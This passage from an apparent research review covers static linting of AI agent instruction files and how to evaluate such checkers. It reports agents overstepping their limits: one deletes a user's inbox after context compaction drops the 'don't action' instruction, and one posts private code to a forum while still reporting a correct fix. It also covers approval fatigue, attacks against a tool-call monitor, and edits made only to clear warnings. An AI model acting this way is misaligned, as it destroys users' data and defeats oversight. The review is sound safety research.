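Li and colleagues are therefore right that a static check can't reliably predict how an agent will behave, but wrong to conclude that it can't find the faults that cause the behaviour. Their study doesn't show how many of the 120 skills a static check would have flagged, because they count only three of the causes and a violation can have several. Missing resources and keyboard prompts caused five violations each, and late rules affected ten skills. Those numbers are small, so most violations probably involved contradictions, gaps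 or undefined terms.

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) describes a broader static audit, using a tool that compares a skill's text with its code, data formats, system requirements and web addresses. Reviewers confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies across 575 skills but, as the title indicates, an inconsistency doesn't always cause trouble when the agent runs.

Agents also do things that a skill's text doesn't mention. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares the commands in 39 skill files with those that Claude Sonnet 5 ran while following them. Of 144 commands, 50 were of a kind that the file didn't contain. In one case, a documented command failed and the agent replaced it with two others, one to download a file and one to display it. A scan of the text could not have listed these commands. But all 50 came from 14 of the 39 skills, and the paper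 rejects the conclusion that static analysis is blind.

### An instruction that disappears during the run

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent deleted hundreds of messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

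Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary when the model's context is nearly full. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware points out that the instruction was exposed to compaction because it was part of the chat. But Yue wasn't certain of the cause. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction that turned up in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

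In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent deleted no email before compaction, but when the user asked it to continue afterwards, it deleted email without permission in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction to wait. By implication, the agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the instruction and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries included it.

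The agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction after compaction, so losing the instruction wasn't the only problem. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The request to continue may also have contributed, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no comparison in which the agent received that request with its full context.

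Summaries omit some kinds of instruction much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that people had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what to change. An agent that forgets what it is building can check its own files, but there may be no record of a limit outside the conversation.

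A linter would find nothing wrong with the wording of Yue's instruction, but it could advise users to put standing limits in a file that the harness sends again after compaction, as Gemini CLI did with the saved preferences that Mason thought it would lose. Wang and colleagues tested another remedy, in which a small model copies each standing limit from the user's messages into a list that the harness adds to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the limits, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. That average is much lower than the 81% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions, probably because Wang and colleagues usually stated a limit only once, at the start of a very long conversation.

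### Doing more than the user authorised

An agent can also exceed its authority while the instruction is still in its context. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of this and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. In the recorded run, the agent posted the user's private code there from the user's account. It then reported the correct fix, so it would have passed a test that checked only the result.

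Researchers from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill published the study in October 2026. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. Overall, the rate was almost the same with more reasoning (19.1%) as with less (19.3%).

Zhang and colleagues go too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. Every task in their study puts the agent under some pressure that could lead it to overstep, and the original cases were all failures. The count also includes harmless actions, such as reacting to the user's own code proposal without permission. A user may reasonably object to those, but they are less serious than a lost inbox.

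The researchers sorted the pressures into 14 types. Five, including vague limits and conflicting permissions, come from the user's instructions or settings, so a linter could look for them. The other nine come from what the agent finds while it works. For example, it may see an urgent message beside the one the user asked about, or discover that the permitted method takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Clearer instructions might help the agent resist these pressures, but checking the request could not show that these situations will arise.

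Two of those nine involve malicious text. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than with a malicious instruction (17.6%). The harness also made a difference. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 18.9% of runs in Anthropic's harness and in about 14% in the other two.

Agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6%). Asking may not have caused the difference, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading the question.

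### The same rules in another language

The language of a prompt may change how its rules work together. In *Imperative Interference* (March 2026), Mason had a model translate Claude Code's 56 prompt blocks into Spanish, French and Mandarin, then removed 22 of the blocks one at a time. Every removal from the English prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average score for following instructions, but most removals from the Spanish prompt raised it. For example, removing the ban on time estimates lowered the score by 0.14 in English and raised it by 0.08 in Spanish.

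When Mason removed instruction blocks in pairs, the average change was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. Mason concludes that the instructions support each other in English and compete in Spanish, but the Spanish figure is so close to zero that it suggests only that the blocks weren't helping each other.

Mason's explanation is that commands carry different social force in different languages. Rewriting three of the Spanish commands as plain descriptions, such as "Task tool: available", moved the average change from +0.010 to −0.055, and some blocks that Mason hadn't rewritten also began to help. But at least one failure has a simpler explanation. The Spanish version turned the name of the Explore agent into an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score for delegating to that agent fell from 1.00 to 0.22. A linter that compared names in the translation with the available tools and agents could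 have caught this.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one prompt, with three trials per test, and no native speaker checked the translations. The tests of removing blocks used only Haiku. The paper also reports contradictory scores for Gemini Flash 2.0, 1.00 and 0.00, for following the same rule in Mandarin. A company that translates its instructions should still test each version, because finding no defects in the English text is weak evidence of how a model will follow the Spanish.

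### Dividing the work

Static checks can cover situations that a tester might never try, such as the £30 order on which R1 and R2 conflict. Barke and Murali would use them to find contradictory sections, dead references, missing dependencies and unclear rules about when to involve a person.

Static checks can also show which trial runs are worth doing. *SkillBridge* (2026) looks for skills that won't work on a particular operating system, such as one that claims to support Windows but provides only a Unix script. It uses fixed rules to find suspicious commands and discard those that the agent wouldn't reach or that the skill already handles. It then tests the most worrying cases first and records a failure only if a run confirms it, so a false alarm wastes a test but doesn't produce a warning to the author.

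Trial runs show how a particular model and harness behave, but they cover only a sample of situations. Suppose the shop's agent skips confirmation in 1% of refunds. The probability that 100 independent test refunds all include confirmation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The shop would need about 300 test refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Even 300 wouldn't help if the tests differed from real use in an important way. Yue's agent worked well on a test inbox for weeks because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

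Software should enforce the limits on actions that could do serious harm. The shop's payment tool could reject any refund without a code that the customer received by clicking "confirm". The agent couldn't replace the code with its own reasoning, and compaction couldn't remove the requirement. ContextCov's executable checks can block some forbidden commands in the same way.

Software can enforce a limit only after someone has defined it precisely. The payment tool needs a setting for £30 refunds, so the manager has to settle the conflict between R1 and R2 first. The limit also needs testing. The door-lock skill had a confirmation step in its code, but one command bypassed it and the other treated a failure as approval. A safer design would send both commands through the same check and keep the door locked if that check failed.

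Once the manager had clarified R3, "Clean up old accounts every Friday", in response to a linter's warning, the shop could test the agent on a full-sized copy of the account records, in a session long enough to trigger compaction. The real deletion tool could move accounts to an archive for 30 days, so that the shop could restore any that the agent still chose wrongly. The shop would need to repeat the trial if it changed the harness or the model.

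## How should warnings be evaluated?

The fairest test of a checker runs it on ordinary instruction files, in which most rules are sound, and measures whether agents perform better after an author acts on the warnings. Most published tests measure something easier. Many use collections in which half the examples are defective, which makes a checker's warnings look far more precise than they would be in daily use.

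### Rare defects and false alarms

Suppose a checker compares 1,000 pairs of rules from a company's instruction files, and ten of the pairs conflict. The checker flags nine of those ten, along with 5% of the 990 pairs that don't conflict.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting pairs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound pairs | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The checker's recall (the share of real conflicts it flags) is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. Its precision (the share of its warnings that are right) is 9 ÷ 59, or about 15%. Its false-alarm rate (the share of sound pairs it flags) is 50 ÷ 990, or about 5%.

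A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, yet about 85% of the warnings are wrong, because there are 99 times as many sound pairs as conflicting ones. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of pairs that conflict (the *base rate*), then

precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

On a test set with 500 conflicting pairs and 500 sound ones, the same checker would produce 450 correct warnings and 25 wrong ones, so its precision would be 95%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 92% on the test set, compared with 26% on the company's files.

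About half the instructions in the test sets that He and colleagues built for ConInstruct contain conflicts, so DeepSeek-R1's F1 of 91.5% there is a poor guide to everyday use. If only one request in 100 contained a conflict, and the model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, about one warning in ten would be right. Those rates would probably change too, since ConInstruct leaves out disputable conflicts.

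Precision also depends on whether a study counts pairs, lines or files, and on how many of them are defective. A model's warnings about conflicts in real AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files were right 57% of the time, but each warning covered a whole file, and at least 16 of the 100 files contained a conflict. A study should therefore report both facts alongside its precision.

Low precision can be acceptable if the defects are serious. At two minutes each, the 59 warnings would take about two hours to read, or 13 minutes for each real conflict. That is worth the time if one of the conflicts would have deleted customer records, provided the author reads the last warning as carefully as the first.

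### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | How many known faults the checker finds | Whether real faults resemble the planted ones |
| Expert labels on real files | How many warnings experts accept | Whether the faults affect an agent |
| Later fixes by maintainers | That someone thought a change was worth making | Whether the warned fault was the reason |
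| Agent behaviour after a repair | Whether the repair changes results for the models tested | Whether the text would cause trouble in other situations |

Planting defects takes little effort, is repeatable, and is the easiest way to measure recall, because the researchers know where every fault is. But the researchers also choose what those faults look like, and real ones may differ. The linter in *λ_A*, for example, did far worse on real files than on planted defects. A test set can also contain accidental clues. ConInstruct puts each contradictory requirement at the end of the request, so a checker could do well by comparing the last sentence with the rest.

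Expert labels on real files avoid this problem, but measuring recall with them takes a lot of labelling. In the example above, the 941 unflagged pairs contain one conflict, and a random sample of 100 would include it only 11% of the time. Reading a few complete files is usually more useful than sampling from many. The labellers also need to record each verdict. Mason recorded no verdicts for Arbiter's 152 findings, and now lists blind verdicts and a second labeller as the first task for future work.

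Maintainers' fixes are useful evidence because maintainers know the project and have no stake in the checker's score. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* uses this kind of evidence for code. It identifies which warnings from Coverity, a bug-finding tool, developers fixed in five open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox.

There is much less evidence of this kind for instruction files. Dos Santos and colleagues examined 383 pull requests linked to changes in such files. Only 17 contained a relevant discussion of the file, and only two of those discussed a problem with its contents. A later change is also weak evidence that a warning was right, because these files change often. In the same study, 31 of the 100 files had between 11 and 20 recorded changes. Researchers should therefore compare how often maintainers change flagged lines with how often they change similar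 unflagged ones.

A warning can be correct even if no one fixes the problem. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a week in May 2009 when hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool for Java code. Of those warnings, 44% led to bug reports but only 16% led to fixes. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

Agent behaviour is closest to what an author cares about, but it can't show for certain whether a warning was right. A warning that an agent could misbehave may still be right after a hundred good runs. Agents also break rules that were judged to be well written. In the study of safety rules in skill files, a model rated every rule as well written in 38% of the skills whose agents broke a rule. A good evaluation therefore needs both labels and trial runs.

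### When two labellers disagree

Two careful labellers can disagree about whether "Clean up old accounts every Friday" is ambiguous. An employee of the online shop who has always archived dormant accounts may see only one meaning, while an outsider sees several. One labeller may count every possible reading and the other only the likely ones. They may also agree on the readings but disagree about whether the difference matters. Or one may have missed a definition elsewhere in the file, which is the only one of these causes that is a mistake.

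A labelling guide can reduce the disagreement by requiring labellers who call a rule ambiguous to write down two readings of it and a case in which those readings lead to different actions. For this rule, the long-standing customer who ordered last week is such a case.

People can label instructions and tools consistently when the categories are concrete. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label 120 agent tools by what they do, such as delete or spend, and by what they affect. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 for the first and 0.89 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. People would probably agree less about whether an instruction is ambiguous, because that depends on which interpretations each person thinks of.

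Raw agreement can hide the problem when defects are rare. Suppose two labellers read 100 rules. Both call 5 ambiguous, both call 85 clear, and they split on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those ambiguous. They agree on 90% of the rules. But each calls 10% of the rules ambiguous, so chance alone would produce agreement on

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

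(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The two labellers agree on only 5 of the 15 rules that either called ambiguous. Researchers should publish these counts along with kappa, and calculate both before the labellers discuss their answers.

An evaluation should also report precision as a range when labellers disagree. If both labellers accept 20 of 40 warnings and only one accepts another 10, precision is 50% counting only the warnings both accept and 75% counting those that at least one accepts. The range is still needed if the file's author settles the disputed cases, because the author can explain what a rule was supposed to mean but not whether another reader could have known that.

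### Warnings that people ignore

Google's engineers judge their code-checking tools by what developers do with the warnings. They count a warning as an *effective false positive* if the developer takes no useful action in response. This definition covers correct warnings that nobody understands, but not incorrect ones that lead someone to improve the code.

At Google, a check that stops code from compiling should produce no effective false positives, and a check that shows warnings during code review should produce fewer than 10%. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning. If the "Not useful" share rises above 10%, the team switches the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

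With 15% precision, the checker in the example would fall far short of Google's review limit. To meet the limit with the same recall, it could raise only one false alarm for its nine correct warnings, which means cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. A team might reasonably accept more false alarms about rules that could destroy data, and far fewer about style. In commercial code checking, when more than about 30% of warnings are false, people tend to ignore the tool and miss real bugs among the false ones.

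People ignore warnings for reasons besides false alarms. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought such tools were beneficial. Fourteen complained about the output, including false positives and too many warnings. Seventeen had trouble customising the tools. Nineteen said that the tools often didn't explain what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do instead. The sample is small, and 16 of the developers worked at one large company, but the complaints fit Google's experience.

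About once a week, someone at Google reported that a check on text formatting was wrong. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to explain the rule. A prompt linter's warnings should also explain the conflicts they report. "On an eligible £30 order, R1 requires the agent to ask for confirmation and R2 forbids it" is more useful than "Instruction conflict, lines 1 and 2."

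The timing of a warning also matters. Google first put its FindBugs warnings on a separate dashboard, which few engineers visited. In a later survey about another tool, Google's developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the company's codebase. This is partly because testing and review had already removed many serious bugs from the older code. Even so, an author is more likely to act on a warning that appears while the file is open than on a report a month later.

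### Approval fatigue

Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. People may overestimate how careful they are, since *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

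Tests of behaviour give more worrying results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

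The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic used the results to argue for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging real files, and weak review by users contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt.

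Linter warnings are easier to handle than permission prompts because the author can read them before a task starts. People also seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, although this may be because plans contain more mistakes than single commands. To encourage closer review, a linter could group related warnings into a few decisions instead of making the author dismiss 59 messages one at a time.

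Fatigue also affects how authors should repair a dangerous rule. Adding "Ask me first" is easy, but it only works if the person reads the question. Yan had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that tried seven actions beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

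Another group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They probably did want some of those actions, since most people may be happy for an assistant to call the airport about a flight. The comparison between groups also isn't fully randomized, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the second group. Even so, a linter shouldn't treat "ask first" as a complete fix for a rule that could cause permanent damage.

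### A trial with placebo edits

A convincing trial would combine labels on real files with tests of agents before and after repairs. It could work like this:

1. Collect about 40 instruction files from different teams, without first checking them for faults. Ask each team to write down what its rules are supposed to achieve.
2. Have two people label each complete file independently, without seeing any warnings.
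3. Run a fixed version of the checker. Mix the passages it flags with others that it doesn't, so that the labellers can judge them all without knowing which drew a warning.
4. For each warning that the labellers accept, ask the team to repair the fault.
5. Make a third version of the file with a *placebo edit*, which changes as much text in the same place but leaves the fault.
6. Give agents tasks that bring out the fault and tasks that don't, such as a £30 refund and an £80 refund for the conflict between R1 and R2.
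7. Run several models on all three versions, several times each and in random order. Whoever scores the runs shouldn't know which version the agent received.

With 40 files, three versions, four models, five tasks and five attempts, the trial would need 12,000 runs. That is fewer than AM-Bench's 20,160. The main outcomes would be:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Completion | Share of runs that produce the required result |
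| Compliance | Share of runs that break none of the limits the team wrote down |
| Questions asked | Necessary questions asked and missed, and needless questions |
| Cost | Tokens per run, plus the time people spend reading warnings and making repairs |

The number of questions an agent asks is hard to interpret without reading each one. An agent that asks about R1 and R2 before the repair has noticed a real problem, but asking the same question afterwards bothers the customer for no reason.

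For R3, the original rule, repair and placebo might be:

- **Original:** Clean up old accounts every Friday.
- **Repair:** Every Friday, archive accounts with no orders in the past five years.
- **Placebo:** Every Friday, clean up the accounts in our system that are old.

The repair and the placebo are each 12 words long, but the placebo doesn't explain "clean up" or "old". If agents improved equally with both, resolving the ambiguity couldn't have been the cause. The improvement might have come from moving "every Friday" to the front, or from making the rule longer and more noticeable. Dos Santos and colleagues point out that small variations in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour. Equal length also keeps the cost comparison fair.

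Suppose compliance were 60% with the original, 64% with the placebo and 85% with the repair. The best estimate of the benefit from removing the fault would be 21 percentage points, not 25. The repeated runs would show how much of the difference might be due to chance. The researchers should analyse the results by file, because 100 runs from one badly written file are not independent pieces of evidence.

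The placebo can't show which part of a repair helped. It could also clarify the rule by accident, so the labellers should confirm that the fault is still there. It doesn't measure the harm from false warnings either. To measure that, the researchers could sample the warnings that the labellers rejected, make the suggested changes anyway and test those versions too.

An evaluation should report results separately for each kind of defect and each model. Repairing a dead reference might make no difference to a strong model that finds the right file by itself, while repairing a dangerous rule could prevent a serious loss. Averaging the two results would do little to help an author decide which warnings to read.

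### When models change

The team has to repeat the trial when the agent's model changes, because a repair that once helped may become unnecessary. A new model in the checker may also change the warnings, even though nobody has edited the file. The team should keep a fixed set of labelled files, rerun the checker on them after each model update, and count the correct warnings it loses as well as those it gains.

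Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's automated check of tool calls in a similar way. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the check. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, a loss that a test counting only gains would not have shown.

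Testing a checker on unseen examples matters because its developers can easily fit it to the ones they have. Yan used 20 of the 120 labelled tools to refine a model's labelling instructions, then tested the model on the other 100. Its labels completely matched the human ones for 69 of those 100 tools. The published totals imply that they matched for 18 of the 20 used for refinement.

The same model can also give different answers without any update. When Yan had it label 10 difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for 5 of them varied between runs. The labels for 10 clear tools never changed. An author who sees a warning disappear from an unedited file has little reason to trust the next one, so an evaluation should repeat the check on unchanged files and report how many warnings appear in only some runs.

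### Edits that only remove the warning

If a team has to reach zero warnings before it can deploy an agent, people will find ways to remove warnings without fixing the defects. Someone could satisfy a check for missing files by creating an empty `refunds-2024.md`, but R4 would then point to a file with no refund limits in it. Someone could also add "Use your judgement if these rules conflict" below R1 and R2, which might satisfy a checker but wouldn't tell the agent whether to ask about a £30 refund. A coding agent told to remove all warnings might make the same edits.

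People already take similar shortcuts with permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A falling number of warnings is poor evidence that the instructions have improved. A better measure is how many of the original faults remain after the edits, as judged by labellers who don't know which warnings have disappeared. The team can also write test cases before anyone starts editing. For example, a test that checks whether the agent can state the maximum refund would catch an empty `refunds-2024.md`, which the linter would pass.

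Authors also need a way to keep a rule that the linter flags and record why. One developer in the 2013 interviews wanted to note, for example, that a warning isn't a problem now but could become one later. The shop's manager could dismiss the warning about R1 and R2 with the note "We sell nothing under £50." If the shop later added a £30 product, anyone reading the note could see that the reason no longer applied.
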